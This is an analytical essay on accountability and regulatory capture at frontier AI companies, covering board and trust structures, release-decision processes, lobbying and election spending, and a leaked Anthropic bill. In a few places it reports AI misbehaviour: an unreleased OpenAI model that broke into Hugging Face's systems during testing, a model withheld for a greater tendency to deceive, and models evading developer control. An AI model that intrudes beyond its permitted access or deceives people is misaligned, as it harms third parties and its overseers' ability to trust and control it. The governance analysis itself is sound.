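# Warning Signs of Weak Accountability and Corporate Capture in AI Companies, and How to Detect Them

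## How AI companies are governed and what accountability requires

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who runs a company, who supervises those people, and what the supervisors can do when they disapprove. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier AI companies, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Governance matters more than usual at these companies because their decisions to train or release a model can affect people who have no vote in them and have never bought anything from them. Boards of directors, trusts, auditors and government regulators are responsible for holding these companies to account.

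Such checks can fail in practice even when they formally exist. Researchers, officials and campaigners therefore look for warning signs, which are observable facts, such as a chief executive controlling most of the votes, that make weak accountability more likely but do not prove it. Interpreting these signs first requires knowing who decides what inside a company.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

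Shareholders own the company, elect its directors, and vote on mergers and changes to its charter. Otherwise they take little part in the business, and a shareholder who dislikes the management usually sells. The directors form the board, which holds the legal power to run the company. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and very large deals, and delegates nearly everything else to the executives. Executives normally decide whether to release a new model, and general corporate law does not require a board vote.

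Shareholders' voting power depends partly on which class of shares they hold. A class is a set of shares with identical rights, and a company can write almost any combination of rights into its charter: ten votes per share, one or none, with or without a claim on the profits. Technology founders often keep ten-vote shares for themselves and sell one-vote shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a more elaborate structure. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, carry none. Class T shares carry the power to elect a majority of the board but no claim on money.

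Directors owe legal duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires them to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors have had to make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and to respond to the risks it identifies.

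Courts enforce directors' duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision when the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and acted in good faith, even if it turned out disastrously. The rule protects cautious decisions as well as reckless ones, so the board of an ordinary corporation can shelve a dangerous model and defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run. The choice would be harder to defend in court if the board said it was sacrificing shareholders' interests to benefit people outside the company.

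The public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens that constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. But directors have wide discretion over that balance, and Delaware's statute lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to weigh harms to other people but does not make the directors directly accountable to them.

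### The legal forms in use

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are ordinary for-profit corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Founder control comes from votes and is not a separate legal category. SpaceX is the same kind of corporation, and Elon Musk has enough votes to decide its shareholder elections, so the directors who supervise him as chief executive keep their seats only as long as he wants them to. Mark Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta.

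OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only after securing conditions. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 of them and regards as most important the requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions.

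Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes have decided the other three seats since the company listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes earlier terms, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who could take negligent trustees to court, as the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the trust agreement was still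 not public in October 2026.

| Legal form | Who elects the board | Who takes the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation (Alphabet, Meta) | Shareholders; founders hold about half the votes or more | Executives, by delegation from the board |
| Founder-controlled corporation (SpaceX with xAI) | Shareholders, in practice Elon Musk | Executives, under Musk as chief executive |
| PBC under a nonprofit parent (OpenAI) | OpenAI Foundation, all seats | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it |
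| PBC with a trust (Anthropic) | LTBT, four of seven seats; shareholders, the other three | Not clear from the prospectus; board and LTBT must approve in special cases |

*Position as of December 2026.*

The entry for Anthropic's release decision is vague because the public documents are vague too. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one exception. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies partly on marginal risk, which is the extra danger a model adds when competitors' models already exist.

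*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that these forms may not matter much. Training and running models costs so much that all three companies depend on investors, and Lévesque concludes that each resolves conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. OpenAI provided some evidence to the contrary in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). But this evidence is weak, because the model had shown a greater tendency to deceive than earlier ones and customers do not want a deceptive product either. OpenAI's mission and its commercial interests may therefore both have favoured withholding it.

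### The path of a release decision

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches "Critical", it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work on it until it has specified those safeguards.

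1. Staff establish whether the rules cover the model. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally falls under them. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, has the last word. A finding that the rules do not apply lets a model skip everything below.
2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The testers can raise an alarm here but cannot halt anything.
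3. The advisory group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, which costs time but is not a refusal.
4. For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report: the ways in which severe harm could come about, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. That last finding is a no, but only in the form of advice.
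5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. A no at this point stops the release.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. A no here also stops the release, provided the directors learn enough in time.

So there are several points where someone can object, but only two where someone has stop authority, meaning the power to halt a model's training, release or use rather than only advise against it. A later agreement with California's attorney general expanded the authority at the second point by letting the safety committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds.

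The advisory group is weaker than its place in the middle of the process suggests. Management appoints its members and chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. Management can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, has no ability to "filibuster". A reasonable argument for this design is that if a panel could block a launch by failing to agree, no particular person would be accountable for the result, whereas a single decision-maker cannot blame a committee. But this argument holds only if someone above the decision-maker actually asks questions.

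OpenAI may also lower its own safeguard requirements if it judges that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, and it must judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold, and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.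 The 2025 rules called for the pause, but OpenAI was rewriting those rules while it was bound by them.

A process built around release doesn't cover harm that occurs earlier. In the breach in Constantin's title, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. The final go/no-go decision could not have prevented this, since nobody had yet proposed to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, accordingly proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Several senior managers would review it, and each would hold a veto, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news item on the proposal. More people could then stop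 a training run than can stop a release. The listed reviewers are a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, so all of them would still work for the chief executive.

### Having to explain and facing a consequence

People use "accountability" to mean many things, from good behaviour to punishment. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, so a forum that could punish the actor but decides not to still counts as a forum.

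If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against the advisory group's recommendation, the group could not demand a justification or impose a penalty, and its members would still depend on management for reappointment. The group is therefore an adviser to the chief executive, not a forum in Bovens's sense. The board is a forum because it can require reports, judge them, reverse the decision and dismiss the chief executive.

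The general public falls somewhere in between. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for major releases, so outsiders get some explanation and can form an opinion of it. Few of them can act on that opinion except by switching to another company. Bovens argued that openness helps a forum do its work, but that publishing information is not accountability unless a particular body has the task of judging it. A company can therefore publish hundreds of pages of test results and still be only weakly accountable.

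Anthropic's trust has the opposite problem, because its main sanction is poorly matched to the decisions it oversees. It can remove the directors it elected, but that is a heavy penalty for one disputed model, and the trust has no obvious lighter one outside the marginal-risk cases. Its position improved in April 2026, when a new version of the company's safety framework gave it regular briefings, the right to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and a say in who does the reviewing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic describes the framework as voluntary.

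Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after a decision, so it is different from the power to veto one. A person can have the power to veto decisions without having to explain how they use it, and a committee can question an executive about a launch it had no power to prevent. For most business decisions, accountability afterward is enough, because the prospect of it influences conduct beforehand and the company can correct its mistakes. It works less well when the harm is irreversible. For example, a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies, even if it dismisses the chief executive.

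### Why overseers know less than the people they oversee

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager, because the agent has more time or skill. Their interests differ somewhat, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. If a project fails, the principal may be unable to tell bad luck from carelessness. Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out the consequences for companies in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The principal can pay for monitoring, and the agent can offer guarantees of good conduct, but both cost money. At some point further checking costs more than it saves, so the agent's conduct always diverges somewhat from the principal's interests.

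In an AI company, this problem occurs at several levels. Shareholders, a foundation or a trust rely on directors, who rely on the chief executive, who relies on the safety staff and their tests. At each level, people choose and summarise what they report to those above them. In a release decision, the advisory group sees a report that employees compiled. The directors, who have other jobs and meet only occasionally, see what management sends them. They can also demand any other document, but only if they know it exists.

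This can happen without bad faith. In Constantin's report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. If the company's most senior researcher did not know what the model could do, the directors had little chance of finding out from management. The new monitoring system meant to address this aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power required.

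Overseers can narrow the gap between what they know and what executives know by hiring their own experts, talking to staff without managers in the room, or commissioning outside tests. They cannot close it, and it is not clear that they should try. A director who knew as much as the chief executive would have to spend as much time inside the company, and would probably come to share the chief executive's outlook. People further from the company face a wider gap. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed because the law does not require companies to disclose much.

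### Why outsiders have a stake

Corporate governance developed to protect investors, and customers can protect themselves by refusing to buy. Neither protection covers people who are harmed by a company's model but never dealt with the company. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most victims of a biological attack on that scale would be bystanders.

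A company that pays for only part of the damage it causes can expect to profit from a release even when the total expected damage exceeds its gain. Suppose a release earns the company *G* and has a probability *p* of causing an accident that does damage *H*. The company pays only a share *s* of the damage, because victims cannot always trace their losses or because the money runs out. On average, it comes out ahead whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *s* × *H*. As a hypothetical example, suppose the gain is $1 billion, there is a 1% chance of $300 billion in damage, and the company would pay for a tenth of it. The company's expected loss is $0.3 billion, so the release looks profitable, but the total expected loss is $3 billion. Directors who served their shareholders faithfully and knew all the facts could still approve it.

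A company that counts only its own revenue might also be too cautious. If the same model would speed up medical research, much of that benefit would go to people who never pay the company. Outsiders therefore have an interest in the company making a good decision, which sometimes means going ahead.

People disagree about whether outsiders should also help decide if a model is released. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for shelving its model but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The main argument for leaving the choice with the company is that its staff understand the model better than any official could. But this is still a principal-agent problem, because knowing more does not give the company a reason to count other people's losses in full. Hugging Face had no say in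 how OpenAI ran its tests, and the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was not yet on sale.

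## What capture means and how it shows in the making of AI rules

People who never deal with an AI company depend mostly on public officials to protect them from it. But AI companies have much of the knowledge those officials need, and the companies and their executives spend heavily on elections. This could lead officials to serve the companies instead of the public, which is one meaning of capture. Critics also use the word for failures of boards and of company missions, and evidence of one kind of capture often doesn't show another.

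### Regulators, boards and missions

Capture occurs when an overseer regularly serves the party it oversees, or another private interest, instead of those it exists to protect. Regulatory capture affects the public bodies that write or enforce rules, such as legislatures and safety agencies. Board capture affects directors, who come to serve the managers they should supervise. Mission capture occurs when the interests of a company's investors, founders or suppliers displace its stated public purpose. Lévesque's claim that AI companies put money before mission concerned mission capture, so it could be true even if no regulator were captured.

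A company can also capture a regulator even when its board holds it to its mission. Suppose the directors overrule the chief executive whenever the mission requires it, and everyone at the company sincerely believes its models will cure diseases. They might still talk a government out of a safety rule that would have protected the public, and their sincerity would probably make them more persuasive.

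One kind of capture can lead to another, though. Conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in 2025 help protect OpenAI's mission. If an attorney general stopped enforcing them to please the company, the mission would lose one of its main protections.

Human-rights and civil-society groups often use a broader term, "corporate capture". *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. The paper includes universities and news media in its account, because companies can influence policy by influencing research and reporting. This breadth suits campaigners who want to trace a company's influence across many institutions, but it also makes it harder to say what a society without corporate capture would look like, since every large industry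 funds some research and speaks to the press.

### From Stigler's theory to a standard of proof

People suspected regulators of serving the industries they regulated before scholars had a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did almost no supervising, and that it would favor the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

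The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry acquires regulation and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, established companies want regulation because it keeps new competitors out, and politicians can provide this and other benefits in return for votes and money. Stigler's examples included state licences for occupations and weight limits on trucks.

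Stigler also proposed detecting capture by working out who gains from a rule and treating that gain as the rule's real purpose. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. Suppose a law requires all developers of advanced AI models to hire outside auditors. Audit firms gain, and so might Google, which can afford audits more easily than a small competitor can. By Stigler's method, these gains are evidence that auditors or Google bought the law, even though legislators may simply have wanted audits.

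Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, wanted a stricter test. They define regulatory capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things. Suppose an agency proposes independent safety tests before powerful models go on sale, and after a year of meetings with companies, its final rule lets them test their own models.

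1. *A public interest that can be stated.* The accuser has to say what policy would serve the public, in terms specific enough for someone else to prove them wrong. Here the claim might be that the public interest lies in preventing catastrophic accidents, and that independent tests prevent more of them than self-testing does. An opponent could reply with evidence that outside testers miss more than the companies' own staff.
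2. *A policy that departs from it.* The accuser has to show a shift away from that interest and towards the industry's. Comparing the agency's proposal with its final rule would show that the text changed. It would not show that the proposal was what the agency would otherwise have adopted. Engstrom (2013) stresses that claims of capture always depend on this kind of difficult counterfactual.
3. *Industry action that caused the departure.* The companies must have intended the shift and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Letters demanding self-testing would help, as would testimony from officials. The accuser should also rule out other causes, such as a shortage of qualified outside testers.

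Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to establish the third step. An industry can benefit from a rule through coincidence, official error or good policy that happens to suit it.

Capture also comes in degrees, which can be defined by comparing *B\**, the net benefit a rule would bring the public without industry influence, with *B*, the net benefit it actually brings. Capture is weak when *B* is smaller than *B\** but still positive, and strong when influence has left the public no better off with the rule than without it. If a rule would have prevented $10 billion in expected damage at a cost of $2 billion, *B\** is $8 billion. If lobbying halves the damage prevented and leaves the cost unchanged, *B* is $3 billion. This is weak capture, and abolishing the rule would cost the public the remaining $3 billion. Carpenter and Moss consider abolishing such rules a common mistake, because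 people who find some capture often recommend deregulation.

Deregulation can be a product of capture. Stigler worried about companies that obtain rules to exclude competitors, but Carpenter and Moss argue that much of the recent concern is about companies that get rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. They also discuss cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. By the same test, a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and the companies deliberately worked to bring it about.

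Very few cases meet this definition. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss say the closest case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry, but they concede that even there it is hard to prove that the industry was the cause. They accept that their standard will miss some real captures because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

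That trade-off makes sense for historians, who can wait. A legislator deciding whether to trust an AI agency's advice may have to act on much less evidence, especially if the possible harm is irreversible. Warning signs would help, but Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, acknowledges that society has not settled on the warning signs of capture. Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works for an agency that neglects its statute, but it helps less with frontier AI in the United States, where Congress is still arguing about what the first such statute should require.

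### Good advice, empty offices and requests for stricter rules

Suppose officials plan to regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A company tells them that this threshold would miss smaller models that are just as dangerous. The officials change the rule, which happens to burden the company's competitors. If the company was right, the public is better off and the second step of the test is not met, whatever the company's motive. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) similarly call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better understanding of the industry.

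But someone still has to establish whether the company was right. An agency without its own experts will accept bad advice as readily as good advice, and an outsider who sees only the meeting and the rule change can't tell which kind the agency received. It therefore helps to find out whether officials checked the company's claim with anyone the company does not pay.

An understaffed agency can also look captured. Interviewees from a philanthropic foundation told Wei and colleagues about racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. They said technology companies broke long-standing rules, sometimes for ten years, because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Ignorance and small budgets explain this regulatory failure without any industry influence. If the companies had lobbied to keep the budgets small, however, the failure would suggest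 capture. An investigator should therefore look at who opposed the agency's funding as well as how rarely it imposed fines.

Capture is hardest to identify when a company asks for stricter rules on itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 1 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked the federal government to impose regulations he had designed on all frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. The proposals had been received coolly outside the company. Anyone who follows Stigler will suspect an attempt to shut out competitors, while a supporter will see a company accepting costs for the sake of safety.

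The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about such requests in general. One thought that some companies could sincerely prioritize public health and safety. Another suggested that large companies want the law to codify what they already do, which would cost them nothing extra and force competitors to catch up. A third doubted the traditional argument about barriers to entry, because a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run is unlikely to be deterred by compliance costs.

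Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied without first choosing between these motives. If the stricter rule serves the public, it is not capture, even if the company also profits. It matters whether the rule would change the company's own behaviour and whether it would replace a stricter rule that already exists or is likely to pass. The company's private statements also matter, because Wei and colleagues found that many industry players who support regulation publicly are much less supportive in private.

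### What experts and news reports can establish

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and ten sets of people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked about the goals of regulation and what the industry wanted, then showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies influence policy. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts, and two others settled their disagreements.

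Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The term covers efforts to decide which problems officials worry about and how they frame them, for example by presenting AI safety as a matter of regulating the businesses that use a model rather than the company that built it. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Donations and gifts came up in only 4.

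Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. This disagreement makes the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test difficult, because a rule that looks captured to someone who cares mainly about safety may look sensible to someone who cares mainly about competitiveness.

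The study is good evidence of what well-placed people believed in early 2024. Its counts are less informative, because the researchers showed interviewees a list, which makes people more likely to mention what is on it, and chose them partly through referrals and convenience. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could say little about captured enforcement. Even experts who had watched companies lobby a legislature couldn't observe what it would have decided without the lobbying.

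The 2026 study by Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and developed a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in the companies they regulate;
- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone else;
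- elusion of law, meaning ways of breaking or getting around legal requirements;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as exaggerating what a technology can do.

They applied the taxonomy to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, but found no capture in 11 of the Reuters stories.

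Influence over public debate and elusion of law were the most frequent categories. The most common mechanisms of elusion were disregard of existing laws, at 17%, and contentious interpretations of them, at 14%. Among the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms, "regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16% of all the articles, complaints about red tape in 15%, and appeals to competitiveness in 12%. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, were also among the most common.

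Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These figures don't measure how common lobbying is, because the researchers chose the hand-collected articles for their relevance to capture, and a news agency reports events, whereas most lobbying is routine and private.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people annotated each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. Discussion can correct oversights, but another team might have reached a different consensus.

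The larger problem is that many of the 27 mechanisms would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A company that breaks a privacy law has captured a regulator only if its influence is why the law is not enforced. A minister who says that a rule would slow innovation may be repeating a company's message, but may also be correct. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address causal effects on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger claim than a count of news reports can support.

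To better judge whether company influence caused a decision, a researcher would need to compare decisions that differ mainly in how much influence companies had. A rule's drafting history sometimes allows this. If officials changed only the clauses that companies had objected to, and internal documents contained no other reason for the changes, company influence would be a likely explanation. Interviews and news reports usually don't include that history.

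### Lobbying, election spending and job moves

Experts rated agenda-setting above donations, but money is much easier to count. US law requires organisations to disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta still led a year later with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

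The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the next three months, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in that half-year than in all of 2025. It lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

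Broader counts give larger sums. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 for 11 technology companies and their trade associations. These totals overlap and measure different things, so they should not be added together. Meta's $5.9 million also isn't all for AI, since the largest technology companies lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety too.

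Another reason a rise in lobbying is weak evidence of capture is that companies spend more when they expect to lose something. The US watchdog group POGO, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), connected a spike in the third quarter of 2026 with bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. A year of low spending might mean that regulators are independent and nothing is on the agenda, or that the industry already has what it wants. Spending is more informative when someone can connect it to a particular clause, a meeting and a later change in the text.

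Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is more than fifty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went partly to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, and partly to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Any total for the dark money groups is therefore probably incomplete.

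These donors have different aims. The super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz figures aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive is asking Congress for regulation. A single total for "the AI industry" can therefore hide conflict between companies, and that conflict would make capture by any one of them harder.

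Punishment also works on people who never receive any money. If a super PAC helps defeat one legislator who sponsored an AI bill, others may decide not to sponsor the next one. Carpenter and Moss discuss models in which officials want to serve the public but fear retaliation. A researcher who checked only whether donations changed their recipients' votes would miss this effect. Bills that sponsors withdraw or weaken after a threat of opposition spending would be better evidence, although legislators rarely announce that they gave in to a threat.

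Calling any of this capture is open to a reasonable objection. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had some say in it. If a candidate promises light regulation of AI, wins and keeps the promise, the public has arguably received what it chose. The reply is that $180 million in spending affects which candidates voters hear about and what they hear. More precise spending data would not settle how much weight to give an election result under those conditions, because that is a dispute about democracy.

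Moves between companies and government, known as the revolving door, are harder to count than spending. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in their 100 articles, six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held stakes in companies while in public office. Their research includes Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for the digital sector who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral. Wei and colleagues reported that AI companies had hired former congressional staff who helped write key AI policies and now work as lobbyists.

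Such moves can also have innocent explanations. Few people understand frontier models well, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have trouble finding experts. The order of events helps distinguish capture from an ordinary career move. If an official's votes on the industry were consistent before they took a job there, the move is little evidence of capture. A change in their votes after job talks began would be more worrying, particularly if colleagues with similar views did not change theirs. Shares held in office are easier to judge because the conflict of interest exists at the time of the decision, with no need to guess about future employment.

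### The leaked Anthropic bill

Company-drafted legislation leaves a better record than a meeting, because its wording shows what the company asked for. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported that the bill's central limit on government power would let officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

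*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, and both would override some state laws. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

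The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. But Hashim also found provisions that improved on the FRONTIER Act, including on company security, failures to contain a model and the automation of AI research. A company that wanted only to weaken the rules would have had little reason to add these.

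Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had publicly advocated the underlying ideas for months, and policymakers wanted to know how they would look in a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices already working on the subject, and that the damage thresholds came directly from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses that power.

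Cimino said that Congress should override state laws only with "a very strong federal standard", and that Anthropic would revise its wording to make clear that states keep an important role. Mowshowitz, a critic of the bill, replied that the draft fell well short of such a standard. Mowshowitz also rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, arguing that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the anger of safety advocates and the company's promise to revise the bill.

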